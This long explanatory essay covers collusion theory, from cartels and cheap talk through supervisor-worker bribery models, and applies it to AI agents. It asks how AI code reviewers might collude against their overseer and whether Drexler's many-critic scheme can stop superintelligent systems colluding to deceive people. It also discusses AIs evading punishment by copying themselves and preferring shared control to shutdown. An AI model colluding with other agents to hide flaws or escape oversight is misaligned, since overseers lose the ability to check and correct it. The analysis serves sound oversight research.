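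Green and colleagues explain why sellers who lack only confidence can rarely get it by reasoning alone, even though each knows that the others want high profits and that a cartel would provide them. A rational seller can rule out any action that would be a bad choice whatever the others did. It can then rule out actions that make sense only if the others choose badly, and so on. But this process never eliminates an action that belongs to an equilibrium. Competing is an equilibrium too, so sellers need some further reason to expect one particular arrangement.

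Two petrol stations on opposite corners of a small town may be able to collude without talking. They sell the same product and post their prices, so each sees a price cut at once and can match it. The obvious arrangement is for both to charge the price that maximises their joint profit. Green and his colleagues treat this kind of simple, transparent market as the exception in which collusion without communication is plausible.

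Small complications are enough to spoil collusion without talking. In an invented example from Green and his colleagues, petrol costs two stations $2 a gallon and they would earn most by charging $3, but each can also attract customers with loyalty rebates that the other can't see. Rebates become more tempting as the price rises. They suggest that the stations might sustain $2.10 without talking, $2.15 if they talk once at the start, and $3 if they keep talking. Some petrol retailers in Ontario evidently thought talking was worth the risk. Several pleaded guilty after investigators found that they had phoned each other to agree on prices.

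Sharing the profits can also require a rule that nobody could guess. In the 1950s, a cartel of American electrical equipment makers used the phase of the moon to decide which of them would win each contract.

Talk matters most where sellers can't see each other's prices at all. Green and his colleagues imagine two makers of industrial plastic bags that submit secret bids for about four large contracts a year. A maker that loses two in a row can't tell whether its rival undercut it, demand fell, the buyer played one maker off against the other, or it was unlucky. It will start price wars by mistake if it retaliates after every loss, but its rival can cheat freely if it never does.

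### When a betrayal may go unnoticed

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, show that cheap talk can solve this problem, generalising a result they published for price cartels in 2016. The sellers in their model can't see each other's prices or sales. Cheap talk helps them because their sales tend to move together more when they charge similar prices than when one undercuts the other.

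As a simplified example, suppose two sellers each have a good or bad month with equal probability. While both charge the high price, their months always match because the same swings in demand affect both. If one secretly undercuts, their months become unrelated, but in this noisy market the other seller still has a bad month exactly half the time.

Without talk, collusion is impossible. A seller's own sales look the same whether or not its rival is cheating, so the seller can't respond to cheating. The rival will therefore undercut every month, however patient it is.

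Now suppose that after each month both sellers announce simultaneously whether their sales were good or bad. If the announcements match, the sellers keep the price high; if not, they compete from then on. A seller that kept its price high knows that the other had the same kind of month. Telling the truth therefore guarantees a match and lying guarantees a mismatch, so it has a reason to be honest even though nobody can check its figures. A seller that undercut can't predict the other's announcement, so whatever it says, it has a 50% chance of a mismatch. The announcements have to be simultaneous because otherwise the cheater could wait and repeat what the other had said.

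Once the sellers can talk, they detect a betrayal half the time, so with the payoffs used earlier, the patience threshold for sustaining the cartel is 0.67. Before they could talk, no amount of patience was enough to sustain it.

The example is extreme, because a real price cut would usually take some sales from the rival and so give the rival some evidence of the cut. Awaya and Krishna's theorem covers the less extreme cases. Without communication, the sellers' payoffs can't exceed a limit that depends on their patience and how well they can monitor each other. With cheap talk, the sellers can get close to the highest joint payoff if their information is related in certain ways.

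The announcements don't raise any payoff, so they count as a way to make coordination easier. But they can also make it unprofitable to betray a trusted partner, as a bonus for successful collusion would. So when a private channel leads agents to collude, an experimenter needs to know what the agents could already observe. Repeating the test with all actions visible would help, because the channel could no longer improve monitoring. Any remaining effect would have to come from something else, such as greater confidence.

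Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation Under Uncertainty*, made this kind of comparison with human players. When players could see each other's actions, talking before the game was enough to produce high and stable cooperation. When they saw only noisy signals, cooperation also started high, but they had to keep talking to maintain it. This would fit the idea that early talk builds confidence and later talk makes up for missing information.

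People don't necessarily cooperate more when their information improves, however. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players saw a signal of each player's action, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In one version, players who acted alike always produced matching signals, so a mismatch proved that one of them had defected. In the other, the signals were independent, and two players who both cooperated would see at least one wrong signal in 36% of rounds. The payoffs were the same, but for cooperation to be an equilibrium, the chance of another round had to be at least 0.54 in the first version and 0.81 in the second. The actual chance was 0.8, so cooperation was an equilibrium only in the first version, though the second narrowly missed the threshold.

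Cooperation averaged 78% with matching signals and 79% with independent ones. All pairs had chatted for two minutes before each game, which may have made them unusually forgiving. The signals were public, so the experiment tested whether people can use related information but not whether they would report it honestly. With matching signals, more than half of the players followed strategies that responded to a mismatch, and most of these never cooperated again after seeing one. With independent signals, about three quarters kept cooperating regardless, apparently because any bad signal could have been an error.

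## Is coordination cheaper for AI agents than for people?

Most of the people in these experiments had to talk before they cooperated reliably, but AI agents may need to talk less. In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AIs will probably be able to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people, because software has options that people lack.

### Merging and copying

Dai's main example is a merger between two AIs that each have a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how much the AI values it. Both AIs could replace their functions with a compromise, in a way that each can verify. They could also jointly build a successor that pursues the compromise and give it their resources.

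A merger would solve even the one-round prisoner's dilemma, which talking can't. Take the earlier payoffs of 5 for betrayal, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being betrayed, and suppose both agents adopt the sum of their payoffs as their new goal. Mutual cooperation is now worth 6, a one-sided betrayal 5 and mutual defection 2, so neither has a reason to betray the other. Measured by their original goals, each gets 3 instead of 1, so both gain from merging. The merger counts as cheaper coordination because it lets the agents commit to something they couldn't commit to before, while the game's original payoffs stay the same.

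Dai drew two implications. The first is that trying to preserve today's legal institutions for AIs to use would probably be futile. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property, but AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace. The second is that developers who want a safe AI to stay competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. This could be difficult, because an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't.

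A sequel, Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), describes a way to make coordination easier without utility functions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Companies stop growing partly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees, who have their own interests and need monitoring. If all the workers were copies of one AI that pursued the chief executive's goals, almost all the costs that come from differing values would disappear. The copies would coordinate on the chief executive's behalf, so easier coordination doesn't have to lead to collusion.

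### Where the savings would come from

Agents that would all gain from a deal may still disagree about how to divide the gain. A merger doesn't remove this problem. If the payoff for betrayal were 8 instead of 5, the sum of the payoffs would be highest when one agent exploited the other, and the exploited agent would have no reason to agree to maximize that sum. One participant in the discussion of Dai's argument said that a merged AI might ignore whichever of its two goals was harder to achieve.

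Dai suggested that AIs able to inspect their own utility functions could feed those functions into a formal bargaining rule, but considered enforcement the bigger problem. In a large company, almost everyone might gain from an agreement to stop shirking and infighting, but nobody can enforce one. Enforcement also matters in war. Suppose two countries both know that A would defeat B with 90% probability, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A the same 90% chance of winning. But without enforcement, B should refuse, because A could attack even after losing the roll, which would cut B's chance of surviving from 10% to 1%.

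The two countries in this example at least agree on the odds. AIs may find it easier to establish such common knowledge, where each side knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on. But they may also get better at deceiving each other, and nobody in the discussion could say which ability would grow faster.

Reading a partner's source code would help with both problems if the code revealed what the partner would do. The opening post of a 2023 forum discussion, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, compared this to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. A neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. An AI could instead run a copy of its partner in a sealed test environment, but it would face the same difficulties as people who test AIs that way. The partner might also choose which code to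 show. If these obstacles are overcome, human overseers could presumably use the same methods to inspect the AIs.

Punishment may be harder among AIs than among people. A person has a body and can't easily hide from the government, but a program that can copy itself to any computer in the world may be able to break a deal and disappear. If it can return under a new name, it escapes a grim player's retaliation and has as much reason to defect as it would in a single round. Agents also can't simply rely on each other's word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested four language models in about 750 scenarios each and found that they easily broke public promises out of self-interest.

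Many AIs may have no explicit utility function to merge. Dai replied in 2023 that self-improving AIs will probably acquire a stable, explicit set of values eventually, because this protects them from manipulation and makes coordination easier. Dai added that even AIs without such values could negotiate over the values of a joint successor, much as two people do when they raise a child, but more easily and reliably.

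Dai also made a broader argument that doesn't depend on merging. Developers will explore a much wider range of minds than evolution did, and some of those minds will be far better at coordinating, a competitive advantage that should tend to help them win out. A critic pointed out that an agent can do even better by taking the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that the argument was about cooperation with a mechanism that keeps it mutual, so it again depends on enforcement.

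AIs with similar training, and therefore similar aims, might find partners easily. The person who opened the 2023 discussion replied that people resemble each other even more. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo then asked what would happen if the world ran on billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, and the copies concluded that they should be in charge. The reply was that cooperating with a near-copy isn't trivial, and that most copies would probably end up working for some group of people. Kokotajlo also doubted that AIs need to coordinate much to take power, since the conquistadors colonised the Americas while fighting each other.

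### Matching without a message

Researchers can now partly measure how easily AI agents coordinate. If two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match, they often succeed, because numbers such as 1, 50 and 100 stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that researchers had earlier put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A typical question offered five options with equal rewards, such as Friday lunchtime or Saturday night. In one version participants just picked an option, and in another they won only if they matched a partner they couldn't talk to.

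Each score below is the rate at which two random participants chose the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice would give a score of 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options would give 5. The Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) columns each pool several large models from one family.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, free choice | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
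| Amsterdam, matching pays | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, free choice | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, matching pays | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When rewarded for matching, the models did about as well as people or better, but they matched almost as often without the reward. A reward for matching raised people's scores by 0.73 and 0.98, and the models' scores by at most 0.29. People matched because they thought about what their partner would choose, while the models seem to have matched mostly because they had the same default choices.

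These habits are strongest within a model family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, the models still did about as well as people in Amsterdam, but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. There, nearly all the people who tried to match chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options. Telling a model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham made it choose Saturday night almost every time.

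More reasoning didn't help the models coordinate. At higher reasoning settings, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate justification for choosing the first option on the list, even though the list was in random order. On a question about years, people who tried to match mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number among the options.

Another game, the Bargaining Table, adds a conflict of interest. Two players each decide, without talking, which of them should get each disc on a board. If they agree, that player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Pairs of students earned a combined 51.5 points on average. When GPT-oss-120B was paired with the students' recorded choices, the total rose to 60.8, close to the 65.6 produced by a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearest player. So models can also divide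 gains without communicating, at least when the board's layout makes one division obvious.

In two studies, current language models made more similar choices than people did. They don't fit one objection to Dai, which was that AIs could have a much wider range of goals and ways of thinking than people, and so be less predictable to each other. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to choose among equally valid answers. Asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time, and their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models and human readers each selected 14 sentences from a typical document of 70. On average, two readers shared 4.1 selections and two models shared 8.7. After correcting for chance, models from 2026 agreed with each other about three times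 as much as models from 2024.

Agents are also improving at tasks that require more than one choice. In an earlier experiment, programs written by models such as GPT-5.2 coordinated poorly with unfamiliar partners, even on simple tasks. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that newer coding agents write programs that work well together even when the agents come from different model families.

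### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model should find it easiest to match each other's choices. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games without communication. Each model was told only that the other players ran on the same model. A score of 0 meant that the copies did as well as in the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, and 1 meant that they reached the best possible joint outcome. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game.

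Several smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, in games where the players had to choose different actions. Two copies that reason identically tend to make the same choice, and they have no basis for deciding which one should give way. This supports another of Hanson's objections, that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Groups of four to six also did much worse than pairs. With three actions to choose from, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of group game, although the two strongest models didn't take part because of the cost.

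Copies can avoid the problem of who gives way if something tells them apart. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), agents moving around a grid sometimes wanted the same goal. Each separately named one of them to have it, so they had to pick the same winner instead of taking different roles. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and with the best model they did so in 99%.

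Copies might even cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. If an agent is certain that its partner will make the same choice as it does, the only possible payoffs are 3 each for cooperating or 1 each for defecting, so cooperating is better. This reasoning, known as superrationality, requires no message, promise or punishment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about halfway between the equilibrium and the best outcome in games of this kind, but all its partners were copies, so the score could also reflect a general habit of cooperating. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence for habit. The larger models in that experiment always cooperated, both with their own copies and with other large models. They defected when paired with a smaller model that usually defected.

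### A thousand agents and two letters

The largest test of this kind offered agents no reward for agreeing. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; revised version in *Science Advances*, 2026) assigned each agent one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z", with half the agents starting on each. A program then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier turns, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree.

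Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority. If $m$ is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, the probability that an agent chooses the first is close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the "majority force". Physicists use the same formula for atoms that align in a magnet. Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, so that $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 0$, the next agent in effect tosses a coin. With $\beta = 1$, it joins the majority about 60% of the time, which leaves the majority roughly where it was. With $\beta = 3.75$, a value that reproduces the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, it joins 82% of the time and the majority quickly grows.

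A growing majority may still not reach complete agreement, because an agent dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$ even when all the others agree, where $\beta$ is the majority force. A group of $N$ agents would therefore have about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when $\beta$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$ (about 3.5 for 1,000 agents), the same threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. The threshold rises with group size, while the majority force of most models falls, so each model has a largest group that can agree within a reasonable time.

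The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The evidence at that size is thin, since the average times to agreement include only one run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents. But these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the more capable ones generally had higher limits.

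De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain around 150 to 200 relationships. The comparison is loose because nobody gave people the same task. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that human groups coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents saw only a list of choices.

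The limits may also depend more on how well agents read lists than on how well they agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) concludes from a re-analysis that agents recognise a strong majority in a group of any size but increasingly miss a weak one as the list gets longer. If that is right, showing each agent a simple tally could raise the limits considerably. However, De Marzo and colleagues found no major decline when they asked models only to count the items in longer lists.

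Agents can also reach agreement without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents met in random pairs, chose from a set of names and remembered only their last few encounters. With every model except the weakest, groups of 24 settled on a common name within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

AI agents don't always reach agreement easily, though. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group of agents running on a small Qwen model had to agree on a whole number. They often failed even when none of them was trying to sabotage the group, and larger groups did worse. Adding a standard algorithm that filters out extreme proposals restored agreement in fully connected groups. So designers can make coordination easier even when the models can't manage it on their own.

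Together, these experiments show that AI agents can settle on a common plan with almost no effort, whereas Cooper and Kühn's human sellers often failed to do so with limited messages. But an agent gains nothing by switching from the group's "k" to "z", so there is no betrayal to detect or punish. The agreement also harms nobody outside the group, and the agents have no reason yet to act against anyone.

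Conformity could still do harm without such a reason. De Marzo told Öz that agents who each behave well can settle into harmful states as a group just by following each other. These agents would not be colluding, because they gain nothing from the result, and changing their rewards might not help.

If the two code reviewers from the earlier example are copies of one model, they may both think of approving each other's code without communicating over a private channel. Each would still need something to gain, such as the saved effort or the joint bonus, and enough confidence that the other will approve its code in return.

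## When do agents collude against the party that supervises them?

Customers who face a cartel can do little except buy less. The company that runs the two code reviewers has more power, because it sets each agent's rewards for approving and rejecting code. But it is also more vulnerable to collusion, because it relies on one agent's report to learn what the other did. If the two collude, it loses the information it would need to detect the collusion.

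The gains are also divided differently than in a cartel, where two sellers both profit from a high price. When a reviewer keeps quiet about a flaw, the agent that wrote the code benefits and the reviewer may get nothing, so the writer may have to offer the reviewer something in return. Economists have studied this problem among people since the 1980s.

### Principal, supervisor and worker

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; final version 1986) describes an organisation with three levels: a principal who owns the firm, a worker who produces something, and a supervisor who reports on the worker. In one example, the worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal sees only that they arrive. The supervisor, a production engineer, inspects a sample and reports how many were faulty.

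If the principal could see every payment inside the firm, it could give the engineer a fixed salary. The engineer would earn the same whatever the report said, and so would have no reason to lie. But a fixed salary also gives the engineer no reason to turn down a bribe. Once the worker can pay in secret, the engineer always reports few faults, so the principal gains nothing by hiring an engineer.

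*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) explains the 1986 model, in which a supervisor can hide evidence but, unlike that engineer, can't make it up. Conditions on the job are good or bad, and only the worker always knows which. The principal wants more effort when conditions are good and has to pay extra for it, since the worker could otherwise slack off and pretend that conditions were bad. If the supervisor proves that conditions were good, the principal saves this extra pay and the worker loses it, so the worker would pay the supervisor up to that amount to hide the proof. Proof that conditions were bad gives them no reason to collude, because the worker wants the principal to see it.

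### The price of silence

Let $V$ be what the worker gains if the supervisor stays silent, and $w$ the reward that the principal pays for the evidence. In Mookherjee's account of the model, a bribe reaches the supervisor intact. Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, adds a transaction cost, since a secret deal carries risks and other expenses. Suppose the worker has to give up $1+\lambda$ for every unit that the supervisor receives. The worker can then deliver at most $V/(1+\lambda)$, and can buy the supervisor's silence when

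$$\frac{V}{1+\lambda} > w.$$

With $V = 100$ and $\lambda = 1$, the worker can deliver 50, so the principal has to pay at least 50 for an honest report. Other values give:

| Worker's gain $V$ | Loss rate $\lambda$ | Reward the principal must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 80 |
| 160 | 1 | 80 |
| 160 | 0.25 | 128 |
| 0 | any | 0 |

A lower $\lambda$ makes coordination cheaper, because the deal costs less to carry out while $V$ and $w$ stay the same. A higher $V$ makes the incentive stronger. Either change can raise the reward needed for honest reports from 50 to 80, so a principal who pays 60 and stops receiving them can't tell which change occurred. If the principal pays 100, only both changes together would corrupt the supervisor. If the worker gains nothing from silence, lowering $\lambda$ has no effect.

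However, the two quantities may not be independent. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, the transaction cost depends on the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervision, and the supervisor's risk aversion. An experimenter who raises $V$ may therefore unintentionally change $\lambda$.

Laffont derives three responses from the inequality: the principal can pay the supervisor more, reduce what the worker stands to gain, or make deals more costly. Rewarding the supervisor for evidence need not raise average pay. If evidence turns up on one job in ten, the principal can promise 50 for it and cut the supervisor's salary by 5. This works only if the supervisor doesn't mind the uncertainty and the principal can cut the salary that far.

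Reducing the stake has a different drawback. The worker's extra pay also motivates the extra effort, so a principal who cuts it gets less work. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making (1991)* reaches the same conclusion about regulated companies, where the threat that officials will protect an industry leads to weaker incentive schemes for the firms in it.

### Favours instead of bribes

Most hidden payments in Tirole's examples are favours, because money leaves evidence. Workers refrain from striking and blame higher management instead of their foreman. Defence contractors hire the civil servants who used to deal with them. No court will enforce such arrangements, so they usually depend on the two parties meeting again. Tirole suggests that this is one reason organisations move managers between posts and pay outside consultants who know less about the firm. Anonymous review at academic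 journals has the same advantage, since the author can't repay an unknown referee.

The model of repeated play shows how long a relationship two reviewers would need. Suppose that every week each finds a flaw in the other's code. An agent gains $V$ if its own flaw goes unreported and earns $w$ if it reports the other's. If both stay silent, each gets $V$. If both report, each gets $w$. An agent that reports while its partner stays silent gets $V + w$, and the partner gets nothing. With these payoffs the patience threshold becomes

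$$\frac{(V+w)-V}{(V+w)-w} = \frac{w}{V},$$

so the exchange can last only if $\delta V \geq w$. The discount factor $\delta$ takes the place of $1/(1+\lambda)$: a favour that the partner will return next week loses value through delay, as a bribe does in transfer. With $V = 100$, $w = 40$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the agents are patient enough. But each still has to be about 67% confident that the other will stay silent, and a private channel might supply that confidence.

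Agents can trade favours most easily when both have something to hide. Laffont describes a model, developed with Mathieu Meleu, in which two agents supervise each other. If both have a secret to protect, they can agree to keep quiet in a single phone call. If only one does, it has to buy the other's silence and risk getting caught. Better supervision can therefore backfire, because agents that often find evidence against each other will often have silence to trade. The principal may do better to ignore one agent's reports, so that its silence is worth nothing to the other.

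Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a payment to stop looking for evidence. This is closer to what the code reviewers do when they approve each other's work unread, because a reviewer who doesn't look has no evidence to hide. A reward for disclosing evidence can deter this kind of collusion only if looking is likely enough to turn something up.

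### What colluders hide from each other

In these examples the supervisor knows how much its silence is worth to the worker. Suppose instead that $V$ is equally likely to be 100 or 30, that only the worker knows which, and that bribes reach the supervisor without loss. The principal pays 20 for evidence, and the supervisor can make only one demand. If it demands 30, it gets 30 for certain. If it demands 100, it gets 100 half the time and otherwise reports the worker for 20, for an average of 60. So it demands 100, and half the time the worker refuses, even though both would have gained from a bribe of 25.

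*Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) developed a general method for studying this obstacle. In its model, agents can talk and make binding side deals at no cost, so private information is the only obstacle to collusion. Laffont took this as a reason to hope that collusion is less serious than one might fear. In Tirole's sampling example, an engineer whose reports nobody could verify was useless. But *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) finds that even an unverifiable report is valuable to the principal if the supervisor and the worker have secrets from each other when they collude.

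When agents see similar things, the principal can compare their reports. If two reviewers read the same code, for example, it can penalise both for any disagreement. Earlier theory had shown that, as long as the agents act separately, even a slight correlation between what they know usually lets the principal take away everything they could gain by keeping it secret. But two agents that agree on what to report will pass any comparison. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, found that the principal then has to accept a less efficient outcome than it could reach without collusion.

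As the agents' information becomes almost identical, the result depends on whether they know each other's information when they make the deal. If they do, Laffont explains, the principal suffers large losses in efficiency. If each agent's information is still private, the principal does almost as well as it could if it knew everything itself.

### Side deals that help the principal

An agreement between agents can also benefit the principal, the party they work for. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in 1990, and Hideshi Itoh, in 1993, studied workers who can see each other's effort while the principal sees only results. Such workers can agree to work hard and hold each other to it.

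As a simplified example, suppose effort costs each of two workers 10 and the principal can reward them only for their joint result. Without a side deal, a worker makes an effort only if doing so raises its own bonus by at least 10. Since both receive the bonus, the principal pays 20 for each worker's effort. If the workers can make binding promises to each other, a bonus of 5 each is enough, because together they receive the 10 that the effort costs.

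Whether coordination hurts the principal depends on what the workers can see. If they can't observe each other's effort and only share out their pay, they may undo the incentives the principal gave them. But workers who can observe each other's effort may make agreements that improve the work, so an overseer who blocks all coordination between agents may lose those agreements too.

### From workers to AI agents

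In an AI system, the principal is the overseer, the worker is an agent whose output needs checking, and the supervisor is the agent that checks it. $V$ is whatever the worker gains when a flaw goes unreported, such as the reward for a finished task or more time to pursue a goal that the overseer would have stopped. $\lambda$ covers whatever the agents lose in compensating the supervisor.

The analogy is weakest at the side payment. An AI agent may own nothing that another agent wants, and if the two never meet again, it can't return a favour. It then has no way to bribe the other agent to stay silent, whatever the value of $V$. But an overseer's rewards can accidentally have the same effect as a bribe. Suppose the writer and the reviewer each receive 60 whenever code passes review, and the reviewer receives 50 for reporting a flaw. The reviewer then has an individual incentive to approve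 flawed code, even if the two agents have never exchanged a message. To remove that incentive, the overseer would have to raise the reward for an honest report above 60 or stop rewarding the reviewer for approvals.

A reviewer may also care about the writer's success, as a copy with the same goals might. If it values the writer's gains at 60% of its own, a gain of 100 for the writer is worth 60 to the reviewer, so a reward of 50 won't make it speak up, even if the writer offers it nothing. In Malenfant's experiment, Fable 5 tended to help its partner at a loss to itself, which suggests that language models can behave this way.

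An overseer that offers large rewards for honest reports ends up rewarding false alarms if it can't check the reports. The supervisor in Tirole's model can't invent evidence, but a language model can easily describe a flaw that doesn't exist.

Finally, economists usually assume that the principal knows the stakes and the transaction costs well enough to calculate the right reward, but an overseer of AI agents may know neither. In its call for research proposals, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation offers to fund work on designing rules and rewards that prevent collusion among the most advanced agents.

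### Can people prevent collusion among very capable systems?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could safely use superintelligent systems they don't trust, by having many such systems propose answers and criticise each other's. The obvious worry is that the systems would collude to deceive people. Drexler replied that this depends on conditions that designers control, and restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*:

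| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Partial collusion is enough | A single defector ruins it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions and little visibility |
| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | No shared knowledge of the situation |

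According to Drexler, designers have ordinary reasons to prefer the right-hand column. Competing proposals produce better answers, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a fixed model that starts fresh on each problem gives more stable results.

Apart from opposed goals, these conditions mainly make coordination harder. Tirole's model shows how strong the effect could be. If twenty critics examine an answer and any of them can expose a lie, a dishonest system has to bribe all twenty. If the overseer pays 50 for an honest report, the total bribe rises from 50 for one critic to 1,000 for twenty. Limiting agents to single decisions also prevents them from trading favours, but an agent that keeps notes or works with the same partners for days doesn't meet this condition.

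Critics of this argument answer that the systems may not need to offer each other anything in return for silence. If twenty systems far more intelligent than people would all do better by working together than by exposing each other, people should not be confident that they have prevented such cooperation. Each system could predict what the others would do and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate. When every AI critic gains directly from the deception, adding more of them doesn't make their silence harder to secure.

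They also doubt that designers can meet the conditions in practice. Copies of one model may cooperate by default, systems connected to the internet are hard to isolate, and language models learn from much the same text. *The One-Word Census* supports the last point, since models from more than twenty developers gave very similar answers. Buying critics from different companies may therefore provide less diversity than it appears to.

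Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so these examples don't refute him. A designer can, for instance, count several copies as one critic and look for diversity elsewhere. But the examples do make it harder to know whether a particular arrangement prevents collusion. The number of systems also matters. Some people who accept the argument for large, carefully designed groups still expect two highly capable systems to collude if nothing constrains them.

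Giving AI systems opposed goals would change their incentive to collude, but critics doubt that developers can train two systems to have exactly opposite goals. If the goals are only partly opposed, both systems could still gain from a deal. For example, two systems that each have the goal of controlling the future might both prefer an even chance of control to certain shutdown by people.

A defender of Drexler's approach could reply that a critic needs only a reward for exposing a lie that exceeds its share of the gains from silence, even if its goals aren't opposed to those of the other agents. The overseer may be able to offer such a reward when the gain is a passed code review. This is much harder if successful collusion would free the agents from their overseer, because they might then take more than the overseer could offer them.

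## Why do pricing algorithms reach high prices without communicating?

The sellers in the best-known experiments on automated pricing are far simpler than the AI systems that worry Drexler's critics, which can predict what the others will do. Each seller consists of a table of numbers and a rule for updating it, starts with no knowledge of the market, and sends no messages. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that such sellers still learned to charge *supracompetitive* prices, which are higher than those independent, competing sellers would settle on.

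### Learning prices by trial and error

The sellers use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The table has a row for every situation the seller can face, known as a state, and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, present and future, from charging that price in that state. In every round the seller goes through four steps:

1. It finds the row for the current state $s$.
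2. It charges the price with the highest estimate in that row or, some of the time, a random price.
3. It receives a profit $\pi$ and reaches a new state $s'$.
4. It updates the estimate for the price $a$ that it has just charged.

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and what the seller has just learned:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

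$\delta$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the profit is 0.3, and the best estimate in the new row is 5. With $\delta = 0.9$, the term in square brackets is 4.8. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the estimate rises from 4 to 4.12. Q-learning is slow because all other cells stay the same.

In the main experiment, two sellers offer similar but not identical products, so the cheaper one gains customers without taking the whole market. Seller 1 sells

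$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units per round, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, which uses the same demand, two competing sellers would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.93 for both products. The sellers choose from 15 evenly spaced prices that run from just below the first figure to just above the second.

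The state consists of the two prices from the previous round, which is enough for a seller to notice a price cut and respond to it. There are 225 states and therefore 3,375 cells. At first the sellers choose every price at random. The probability of a random choice then falls by a constant proportion each round, reaching 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million.

The demand formula also gives the patience threshold. Each seller earns about 0.223 per round if both charge the competitive price and 0.337 if both charge the monopoly price. A seller that undercuts a rival at the monopoly price can earn at most 0.412. The threshold is therefore $(0.412-0.337)/(0.412-0.223)$, or about 0.4, which is below the discount factor used in the main experiment.

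### Did they learn to collude?

Calvano and colleagues measured success as the *profit gain*, which is 0% if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. The average over 1,000 sessions was 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed.
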